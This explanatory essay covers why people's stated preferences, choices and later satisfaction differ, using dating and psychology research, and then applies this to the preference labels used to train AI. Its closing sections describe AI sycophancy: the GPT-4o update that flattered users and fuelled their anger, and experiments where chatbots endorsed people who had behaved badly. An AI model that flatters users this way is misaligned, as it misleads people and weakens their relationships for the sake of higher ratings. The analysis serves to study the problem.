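The psychologists Tabea Zorn and Christian Unkelbach studied dislikes more generally in seven experiments with 1,074 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists find a hidden asymmetry in how people judge potential partners*. In the first three experiments, about 300 people listed traits they would look for and traits they would avoid when dating online. On average, they listed about four traits to look for and between two and three to avoid. The good traits were much alike, but the bad ones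 varied widely in meaning. In later experiments, the negative traits were much more informative than the positive ones for predicting hypothetical dating choices.

Daters' lists of what they want would improve predictions more when their preferences vary. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95 of 100 daters want a loyal partner. A prediction that all 100 will like a loyal man is wrong for five of them, so their lists can correct at most five mistakes. If 40 of the 100 can't stand bluntness and the rest don't mind it, making the same prediction for everyone produces at least 40 mistakes, and the lists could correct most of them.

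The same reasoning may explain why religiousness stood out in the 43-country survey, and it suggests a matchmaker should ask Maya what she can't stand. But few people mention their faults in a dating profile, so she may not learn that a man is blunt until she meets him.

### What people do on real platforms

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely's *What Makes You Click?* (2010) used records from an American dating site to study which profiles people viewed and whom they then contacted. Unlike choices between invented profiles, these real choices may depend on whether people expect a reply. A woman might not write to a very handsome man because she expects him to ignore her, and her silence would then look like a lack of interest. The researchers tested whether people held back for this reason and found no evidence that they did.

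On one dating site, women gave more weight to income relative to looks than men did. Men's choices agreed with the preference for partners of their own race that they stated in their profiles, but women's did not.

According to Petrova (2025), in *New psychology research sheds light on how “vibe” and beauty interact*, a more recent study by Junkyu Jang and colleagues analysed 10,619 users of a large South Korean dating app, each of whom had been evaluated by at least 15 others. The researchers used an AI model to rate the users' faces from their photographs and to detect signs of a busy social life (such as groups of friends), wealth (such as luxury goods) and culture (such as books and musical instruments).

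Facial beauty was a leading predictor of matches for both sexes, and going from the lowest to the highest level could double a man's match rate. Signs of friends and culture also helped both sexes. Signs of wealth helped men but helped women much less. This agrees with Hitsch and his co-authors but not with the simulated German app, where neither sex paid much attention to occupation. The difference may be that a photograph of an expensive restaurant impresses people more than a job title does.

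Very good-looking users gained less from these extra signals than the separate effects would suggest. The signals may still have helped them, although Petrova describes this as a strategy that can backfire. If beauty adds 10 points to someone's match rate and a lively photograph adds 5, the two together might add 12 instead of 15, so the photograph would still add 2 points.

The effect of beauty on the Korean app also looks smaller than the German experiment would suggest. If the German pictures were spread evenly in attractiveness, the formula predicts that an otherwise average profile would win 8% of the time with the least attractive picture and 57% with the most attractive, a sevenfold increase compared with a doubling in Korea.

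Part of the gap probably comes from the task. In the German experiment, participants could match with only one of three people, so a slightly better face could decide the choice, whereas app users can usually say yes to as many people as they like. The AI model's ratings of beauty also contain errors, which would make beauty seem less important than it is. The Korean results may partly reflect other things that good-looking people do differently, because nobody assigned the photographs at random.

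### How far survey answers match real behaviour

Differences like these are hard to interpret when the experiment and the platform involve different people and different profiles. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto found a much closer comparison in Switzerland for *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). Until 2003, some municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet giving each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and other details.

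Because the researchers knew what voters had read, they could put the same information in a survey. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and randomly assigned each to one of five versions. Everyone completed ten tasks. Some versions described the applicants in prose, as the leaflets had, and others listed their details in a table. The researchers then compared 21 effects in the survey, such as the effect of coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands, with the effects in the real votes.

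| How the survey presented applicants | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) | Correlation with rejection rates estimated from the real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two in prose, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
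| One in prose, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best version of the survey reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though one might expect people to hide such a prejudice from a researcher. The version that described one applicant in prose looked most like the leaflets, yet it showed no clear penalty.

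The average errors are less impressive than they seem because most of the real effects were close to zero, so a guess of no effect would have been nearly right for most attributes. The correlations in the last column are a better guide, and they differ a great deal between versions.

Attention seems to explain much of the difference. When participants saw one applicant at a time in prose, 72% accepted everyone, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully. With two applicants in a table, 56% accepted everyone. Such responses make every attribute look unimportant.

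The survey's results also depended on who answered it. When the researchers repeated the forced-choice version with students and staff at a university in Zurich, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.23. This is a concern for the German dating experiment, whose participants came from a panel that people join largely for entertainment. Witmer and colleagues accept that some may have exaggerated their experience of dating apps to take part.

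Even the best version underestimated how many applicants would fail. It predicted that voters would reject 21% of them, but they rejected 37%. If dating is similar, a good conjoint experiment could show that looks matter more than height and still be quite wrong about how often Maya says yes.

In a later comparison, *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 applications to employers in Germany and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers almost identical applicants in a survey. The survey answers did not correspond well with what the employers had done, even after the researchers excluded people who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort.

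Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, likewise describe the results of such comparisons as highly varied. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* suggests one possible reason: intentions may match behaviour more closely when little is at risk. An employer risks far more by hiring the wrong person than a dating-app user does by swiping.

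Swiping also resembles the Swiss votes in that people know little beyond the description they are shown. Both points make it plausible that a well-designed conjoint experiment can predict which profiles win swipes. They give much less reason to trust its predictions of whom people will date, because a date takes an evening and reveals things that no profile contains.

### From a swipe to a relationship

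These studies measured which profiles people chose, not how satisfied they were, and those choices could depend only on what the profiles displayed. Tom's patience could not influence Maya's swipe because the app didn't show it. If the app had displayed a patience score, she might have given it some weight, just as the German users gave some weight to an IQ score they would not normally see.

Researchers have followed some online daters from before their first meeting into relationships. On average, the daters liked each other less after meeting, even if they were experienced at online dating. Their judgments of each other before meeting generally didn't predict how long any relationship lasted, but their judgments of many qualities shortly after meeting did.

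Choices made from profiles may still be informative, because people seldom meet anyone they have already rejected, and this weakens the correlation among those they do meet. Suppose Maya's interest in a man's profile correlates at 0.30 with how happy she would be with him, across all the men on the app. If she meets only the tenth who interest her most, and both her interest and her happiness follow a bell-shaped distribution, the correlation among the men she meets is 0.13. A study would need about 475 couples to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, compared with about 85 for a correlation of 0.30.

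More data from ordinary app use can't fully solve this, since the app never records how Maya would have got on with the men she swiped left on. To find out, researchers would have to persuade people to go on dates with some of those they had turned down, then follow any resulting couples long enough to ask whether they were happy.

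## Why stated preferences, choices and satisfaction differ

Suppose Maya's list favors one man, her swipes favor another, and she ends up happiest with a third. The matchmaker's next step should depend on why they differ. If Maya doesn't know what attracts her, the matchmaker should ignore her list and study her swipes. If the app makes her exaggerate small differences between men, her swipes will reflect that mistake, and her list may be the better guide. Part of the disagreement is statistical, because one trait among many has little effect, but psychologists have also found several ways people misjudge or revise what they want.

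### Not knowing one's own reasons

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe why they like something, so when asked, they offer a plausible theory of why a person would like it. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

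Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and people choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to find. Another of their experiments is closer to dating. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when actually their dislike had affected how they saw the features. Maya could make the same mistake. If she comes to like Tom because he is kind, she may start to find him handsome and conclude that she prefers handsome men.

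Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13% of these swaps at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

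Other researchers have reproduced this "choice blindness". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps immediately. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, counting swaps they mentioned only afterwards.

But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked participants after the experiment to pick out the pairs they thought had changed. With colour photographs, 41 participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. Nine of the ten who had never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study, 23 participants identified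 only 29%, and some of those were probably lucky guesses. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither mentioned nor identified later, so something had apparently surprised them. Choice blindness is therefore probably rarer than the first experiment implied, though the evidence against it is weakest for strangers' faces.

Insight into one's own choices is easier to test when those choices do have reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reported weights with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists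 had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

Participants might have inferred their reasons from their past choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed strangers all of a person's choices and paid them for accuracy. The strangers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, which suggests that people have some direct knowledge of how they choose. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. Farber (2026), a student thesis, found limited insight into food choices among 471 people, but each made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights.

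These results make it hard to argue that people are generally unaware of their reasons. But Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose, showed them the attributes on a screen, and questioned them after they had chosen. Maya, by contrast, writes her list before she meets anyone, and she won't have a table of each date's attributes in front of her. Eastwick and Finkel add that people seldom choose a partner, so they get little practice at learning what influences their choice.

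The researchers suspect the speed daters' lists were mostly shared theories about what is attractive. This would explain why men and women gave stereotypical answers but then reacted alike. It would also explain why, in the 43-country survey, the average person's ideals predicted people's feelings as well as their own ideals did. People's distinctive tastes still made a small difference in that survey, so their lists reflected some self-knowledge.

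*Self-Knowledge*, a review article, distinguishes ordinary limits on introspection from cases in which people repress or suppress what they would rather not know. Men and women both understate how much looks matter to them, perhaps because they don't know or because they don't want to think of themselves as shallow. In either case, asking Maya the same question more carefully probably won't help much, and a researcher would do better to infer her tastes from how she reacts to people.

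### Predicting how something will feel

Maya may know what she likes today and still misjudge how a relationship will feel. People usually expect an event to affect their feelings more strongly, and for longer, than it does, an error the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call impact bias. It happens partly because people give too much weight to whatever holds their attention and underestimate how well they will adapt.

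In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the first five years after being denied tenure, a permanent post. Their predictions averaged about 3.4 on a seven-point scale, but academics who had been denied tenure within the past five years averaged about 4.7. The paper also found a similar error in predictions about break-ups.

Later experiments traced part of the error to the wording of the question. When researchers asked people how they would feel in general, most answered how they would feel while thinking about the event, and a clearer question reduced the overestimate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias persists. *Impact Bias or Underestimation* argues that people's forecasts depend too much on the specifications of an outcome, such as its size, because experiencing an outcome takes up attention that forecasting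 it does not. People may therefore overestimate or underestimate their feelings, depending on the specification.

Impact bias matters here only where it is uneven. Suppose Tom would raise Maya's happiness by 1 point and another man, Ben, would raise it by 0.5. If she doubles both figures, she expects 2 points from Tom and 1 from Ben, and still picks Tom. But if she triples Ben's figure and leaves Tom's alone, perhaps because Ben's photograph holds her attention, she expects 1.5 points from Ben and picks him. Likewise, if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, their forecasts would correlate with their later satisfaction just as well as accurate forecasts would.

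Strong feelings are one likely reason that people's stated preferences differ from what they later want. The economist George Loewenstein argued that people who are calm fail to foresee what they will want when they are aroused, which he called an empathy gap. Eastwick and Finkel imagine someone who praises loyalty and reliability while chatting with friends, then soon afterwards strongly desires someone unpredictable and exciting.

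Ariely and Loewenstein tested the idea in *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), in which 35 male students answered questions about sex, some of them while sexually aroused. One question was whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know. On a scale from 0 to 100, the calm students averaged 88 and the aroused students 69. The sample was small, and the students reported only what they thought they would do.

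An empathy gap would help explain why people in the 43-country survey ranked "sexy" and "a good lover" too low. It would also explain why the Northwestern students' predictions about the speed-dating event did no better than their general ideals, since they gave both while calm. But arousal doesn't seem to be the main problem. If it were, lists made while calm should work better once the early excitement has passed, yet people's distinctive tastes mattered no more in established relationships than among single people.

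If researchers asked Maya for her preferences both when she was calm at home and just after a date, they would have to decide which answer to use. Her answer after the date may better predict whom she sees again, and her answer at home may better predict whom she is glad to have married.

### Comparing options side by side

Even a calm and self-aware person can misjudge options because of how they are presented. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) point out that people usually compare options when choosing but then live with only one. When Maya looks at two profiles together, a man who earns £70,000 looks clearly better off than one who earns £60,000. If she lives with either man, she has no second salary to compare with his and may notice only that the money is fine.

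Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 9. Four other groups saw one figure each.

| Copies sold | Happiness when students saw all four figures | Happiness when students saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
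| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the sales figures thought that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would add 5.2 points of happiness. Between groups who each saw a single figure, the difference was 0.7 points. The difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies was smaller when students saw all the figures (1.7 points) than when they saw one (5.0). Without a comparison, people can still tell good from bad but can't easily tell good from slightly better. The effect disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades, since students already know how good a B is.

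In another experiment, with 243 students in China, some students made a real choice. They could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one option without hearing of the alternative, and rated their experience from −4 to +4. Those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41, and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to their ratings.

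Exaggerated expectations about the chocolate, which Hsee and Zhang blame for the bad choices, can't fully explain them. Students choosing for themselves expected the pleasant task to beat the unpleasant one by 3.1 points, and the large chocolate to beat the small one by only 1.3. If those feelings simply add up, most of them should have chosen the pleasant task. Perhaps they felt that a sensible person takes the larger reward. Hsee and Zhang also list rules, principles and people's own theories of rationality among the causes of poor choices.

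*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 824 people. The poem-book study, in which the outcomes were imaginary, replicated. The study in which people handled lists of pleasant or unpleasant words did not, so the evidence that comparison misleads people about real experiences is weaker.

Dating apps seem likely to produce this bias because they invite people to compare traits such as height, job and age. The bias is more likely to affect how people weigh looks than height or IQ, since participants in the German dating-app experiment gave almost no weight to height or IQ even though they saw three profiles side by side. Maya might reject a good-looking man for a slightly better-looking one and never notice the difference once they were together. To test this, researchers could randomly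 show some users one profile at a time and others three together, then ask both groups how happy they were with the people they had met. If comparing profiles turns out to be the problem, Maya should judge each man by himself.

### Having to give reasons

Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students evaluated five posters and chose one to take home. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the others were a cartoon and two photographs of cats with funny captions. Half the students explained what they liked or disliked about the posters. The rest explained why they had chosen their degree subject, so both groups had to give reasons for something.

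Students who hadn't analysed the posters rated the paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at about 4, and 95% of them took home a painting. Those who had given reasons tended to choose differently, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people asked for reasons turn to whatever is easy to put into words, and it is easier to say why a caption is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant. These reasons influence the choice, but people's original taste returns after they take the poster home.

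Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had found something similar with strawberry jam. Among 49 students, those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who simply rated them. A second study with 243 students found a similar effect for choosing college courses. Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of whether people will enjoy what they choose, so the poster study is more relevant. But the poster study is more than thirty years old and should be directly replicated, which seems never to have been done.

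The idea fits some of the dating results. Smell, one of the traits that people in the 43-country survey ranked too low, is harder to describe on a profile than ambition, humor or being well read. But this doesn't show that writing a list changed anyone's choice. The speed daters described their ideals days before the event, and nobody knows whether the effect of giving reasons lasts that long. It is still safer for researchers to let people choose before asking them to explain.

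### What forms in a meeting or a choice

The explanations so far assume that Maya has a preference that she misreads or misapplies. In some cases, she may not have a preference yet. Tom might be funny only with Maya, because she laughs at the right moments and he relaxes. His humor would then depend on both of them, so it can't appear on her list, in his profile or in her past swipes.

The speed-dating data are consistent with this, since questionnaires couldn't predict the part of desire specific to a pair. But the questionnaires may have missed many tiny effects of ordinary traits, so the data don't prove that chemistry is something new that two people create. Either way, a matchmaker should arrange a short meeting before relying on anyone's forecast.

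People can also form a preference while answering a question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets, such as a near-certain $4 against a one-in-three chance of $16. They asked 173 students to choose between the bets, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. People seem to focus on the odds when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the result with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, but their experiments reproduced it.

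If a person prefers one bet when choosing but puts a higher price on the other, neither method obviously reveals what they really want. Consistent answers don't settle what they want either. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020) describes a finding by Ariely and colleagues (2003) that an irrelevant number can influence the first price people put on an unfamiliar thing, and that their later prices are then consistent with the first.

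Choosing can also change preferences. Early experiments found that after people chose between two things they had rated equally, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the other one lower. Critics pointed out in 2010 that people probably already liked the thing they chose slightly more, so the later ratings could differ even if their preferences hadn't changed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, combined 43 studies designed to avoid this problem, with 2,191 participants, and still found that choosing changed preferences.

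The change may not last. In the choice-blindness study in Singapore, people's preferences moved towards the faces they believed they had chosen, but the shift lasted minutes, not days or weeks. Some preferences hardly move at all. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012) accept in *Preference Change through Choice* that no psychologist's trick could make anyone prefer a death sentence.

People's romantic ideals shift towards the traits of a new partner but stay partly stable over many years, so people can't have made them up entirely on the spot. A researcher can separate the stable part from the rest by asking about the same preference in different ways and on different days.

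### Wanting something other than satisfaction

A choice that fails to make someone happy may not have been a mistake. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones examined this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012) by asking people both questions about pairs of imaginary options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 that left time for six.

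The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, so expected happiness was a good guide to choice. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness, but some was systematic. In the two-job example, people were more likely to choose the higher salary than to say it would make them happier. Across the scenarios, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

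Forecasting errors can't explain these gaps, because Benjamin and his co-authors compared people's choices with those same people's forecasts, accurate or not. But participants didn't have to live with their choices, and the study doesn't show that every gap is reasonable. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who believe that life is priceless but don't wear a seatbelt. Inattention or weak self-control explains this more naturally than a considered wish for something other than survival.

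Maya may want a partner who shares her religion because she thinks raising children in it is right. If she marries such a man and rates her satisfaction at 5, when another man would have made it 6, her list still predicted something she cared about more than satisfaction. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would count this as an error and might recommend the other man.

This defence can be too convenient, since almost any bad choice can be made to look wise by inventing a purpose for it afterwards. One can test it by asking people beforehand what they want the choice to achieve, and later measuring both whether it did and how satisfied they are. A matchmaker who did this might find that some clients' lists predicted quite well what kind of lives they would have, but not how happy they would be.

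| Cause of the disagreement | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|
| People don't know what sways them | Infer their tastes from their reactions to real options |
| They misjudge how an outcome will feel | Ask again after they have lived with it |
| They answer calmly but choose when aroused | Ask in both states, and decide which answer should count |
| Comparison magnifies small differences | Have people judge each option by itself |
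| Giving reasons changes the preference | Let people choose first and explain afterwards |
| The quality exists only between two people | Arrange a short trial before asking for a judgement |
| The preference forms during the question | Ask in several ways and rely on what stays the same |
| People want something besides satisfaction | Ask what the choice is for, and measure that too |

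## What the preference labels used to train AI record

Maya and Tom have quarrelled. He missed dinner with her parents because of work, and she complained about it to one of his colleagues. She asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong, and it gives her two answers. One says she had every right to speak up. The other says she may have embarrassed Tom at work and should apologise. Within a minute, and before she has spoken to Tom, Maya picks the answer she thinks is better.

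Her pick is a revealed preference and, like her swipe, a forecast. She may know by next week how good the advice was, but the developer will already have recorded her pick as the label.

A paid contractor who chooses advice on her behalf has never met Tom and won't hear how the quarrel ended, so they wouldn't learn which kind of advice works even after years in the job.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who haven't yet acted on an answer or checked its claims tend to judge it by what they can see immediately, such as how fluent and coherent it is.

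A label isn't good evidence of how people themselves behave, either. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the answers people want from an assistant and the answers they would give themselves. Someone who writes brief, incomplete replies may still want an assistant to be patient and thorough. In three sets of preference labels, the researchers found no consistent sign that people preferred the more human-like of two answers.

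### What optimising the label does

It helps to split the label into two parts:

label = u + b

Here u is how much the answer eventually benefits the person, and b, the impression component, is everything else that raises or lowers the label, such as flattery or a confident tone. Maya only picks an answer, but a reward model fitted to many picks with the Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a score of this kind.

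Suppose the answer that takes Maya's side would do some harm (u = −1) but pleases her a lot (b = 3). The answer that suggests an apology would do some good (u = 1) and neither pleases nor annoys her (b = 0). The first answer's label is 2 and the second's is 1, so the harmful answer is rated higher.

One bad pick doesn't matter much. What matters is whether answers with higher labels tend to be more beneficial overall. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest label. If labels follow a bell-shaped distribution, the winner's label is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each extra point on the label predicts a certain amount of extra benefit:

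slope = cov(u, label) / var(label) = [var(u) + cov(u, b)] / var(label)

The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation (sd). The covariance, cov, is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both their standard deviations. The term var(u) appears because the label contains u itself. Multiplying the slope by the winner's lead gives

expected gain in u = 1.77 × [var(u) + cov(u, b)] / sd(label)

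The standard deviation is always positive, so choosing by label raises u only if cov(u, b) > −var(u). Two cases show what this means.

| | Impression unrelated to benefit | Impression opposed to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of u | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of b | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation between u and b | 0 | −0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the label | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Average rise in the label | 2.50 | 2.85 |
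| Average change in b | +1.25 | +3.07 |
| Average change in u | +1.25 | −0.22 |

In the first case, half the improvement in the label is real. In the second, people end up slightly worse off than if the developer had picked an answer at random. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell which case is which, and would probably be more pleased with the second because the score rises further.

Dividing the condition by both standard deviations shows that choosing by label helps if the correlation between u and b is above −sd(u)/sd(b). When impressions vary less than benefits, that threshold is below −1, the lowest possible correlation, so even a biased label is useful. When impressions vary twice as much as benefits, as in the second case, the threshold is −0.5. Choosing by label therefore does harm only when impressions vary more than benefits and pleasing answers tend to be worse.

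A developer can improve the result by reducing the impression component without removing it. In the second case, if better instructions to raters halved its standard deviation from 2 to 1, the loss of 0.22 would become a gain of 0.79, even with the correlation still at −0.6.

The same condition applies to RLHF, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). If the reward equals the label and all the variables are normally distributed, training changes the average benefit, u, by [var(u) + cov(u, b)]/β. With β at 1, average u rises by 1 in the first case and falls by 0.2 in the second. Halving β makes training push harder toward high-reward answers, which doubles both the gain and the loss.

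Raters' random mistakes are less dangerous than impressions they share, because averaging their labels reduces only the random mistakes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If b in the first case were only such noise, averaging the labels of nine raters would increase the gain from 1.25 to 1.68. If b came instead from all the raters liking the same confident tone, the gain would stay at 1.25 no matter how many raters the developer hired.

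(Not every change of mind is noise. Keswani and colleagues note that some people may have revised their views after thinking about them, and a developer would want to keep those revisions.)

The reward model adds errors of its own, because developers fit it to a limited number of comparisons and then use it to score answers unlike any that people have judged. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, explain that training favours whatever answers the reward model overrates, so these errors don't average out. More labels can correct such errors, but not an impression that the raters share.

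### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of labels misleading a developer happened in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. (AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people sycophancy.)

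Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs, side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. If flattery had inflated the ratings used in training, it would inflate these measures too. They track the sum u + b, so they can't show that b has grown at the expense of u. The expert testers at least judged the model by a different standard, which was whether it followed OpenAI's written guidelines for its behavior.

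OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the episode can't isolate the effect of any one change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't measure whether users were worse off. It also says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs ratings are worthless. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

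### Flattery in experiments

Experiments can test more directly whether people prefer answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters behaved badly, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time.

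The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the effect of flattery in points, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
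|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varying who supposedly wrote the reply | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. A developer who trained on these ratings would get a more flattering model.

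When people believed an AI had written the reply, they rated it lower and trusted it less, but were no less influenced by it. So a low trust rating doesn't mean someone has discounted the advice.

It is less certain that the flattered people were worse off. The study recorded what they intended to do, not what happened to the relationship. Only the imagined conflicts came with an outside verdict, so some people who discussed real conflicts may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild support. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing.

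*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of the paper's studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the flattering or the neutral version. The flattering version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This supports the suspicion that disapproval explains some of the earlier result, though blame is not the same as willingness to apologise.

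Their main study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. After each session, people who used the flattering version rated the conversation as more helpful than users of the other versions did. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

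This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing immediate ratings with realised satisfaction, and the two gave opposite results. But the effect was small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. People who used the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as the other participants did, and their mood was no worse. The researchers also chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

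The result also suggests that asking people later whether they are satisfied can miss harm. People who used the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. If a developer had asked only how satisfied they were with it, their answers would have confirmed the early ratings. The harm was in how they felt about other people, which few developers would think to ask about.

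In a separate study, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it said it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. But a different group had told Ibrahim and colleagues that being understood and encouraged mattered much more in a conversation with someone close to them than in one with an AI. As in dating, what people said they wanted poorly predicted what they chose.

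Besides flattery, a developer's 16 candidate answers to Maya will vary in accuracy, clarity and common sense, and raters can often see those differences. So the overall correlation between impression and benefit could be positive even for personal advice. Still, these experiments establish that training on ratings will push a model towards flattery unless something else counteracts this.

### Rating the same answers twice

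A developer could estimate the impression component by asking people to rate an answer when they read it and again after they have used it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that does this. The extension prompted people for ratings when they finished a chatbot conversation on a subject such as travel, shopping or homework, and again when they received an email on the same subject, such as a hotel booking.

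Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Ratings of clarity fell in 29 cases and never rose. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

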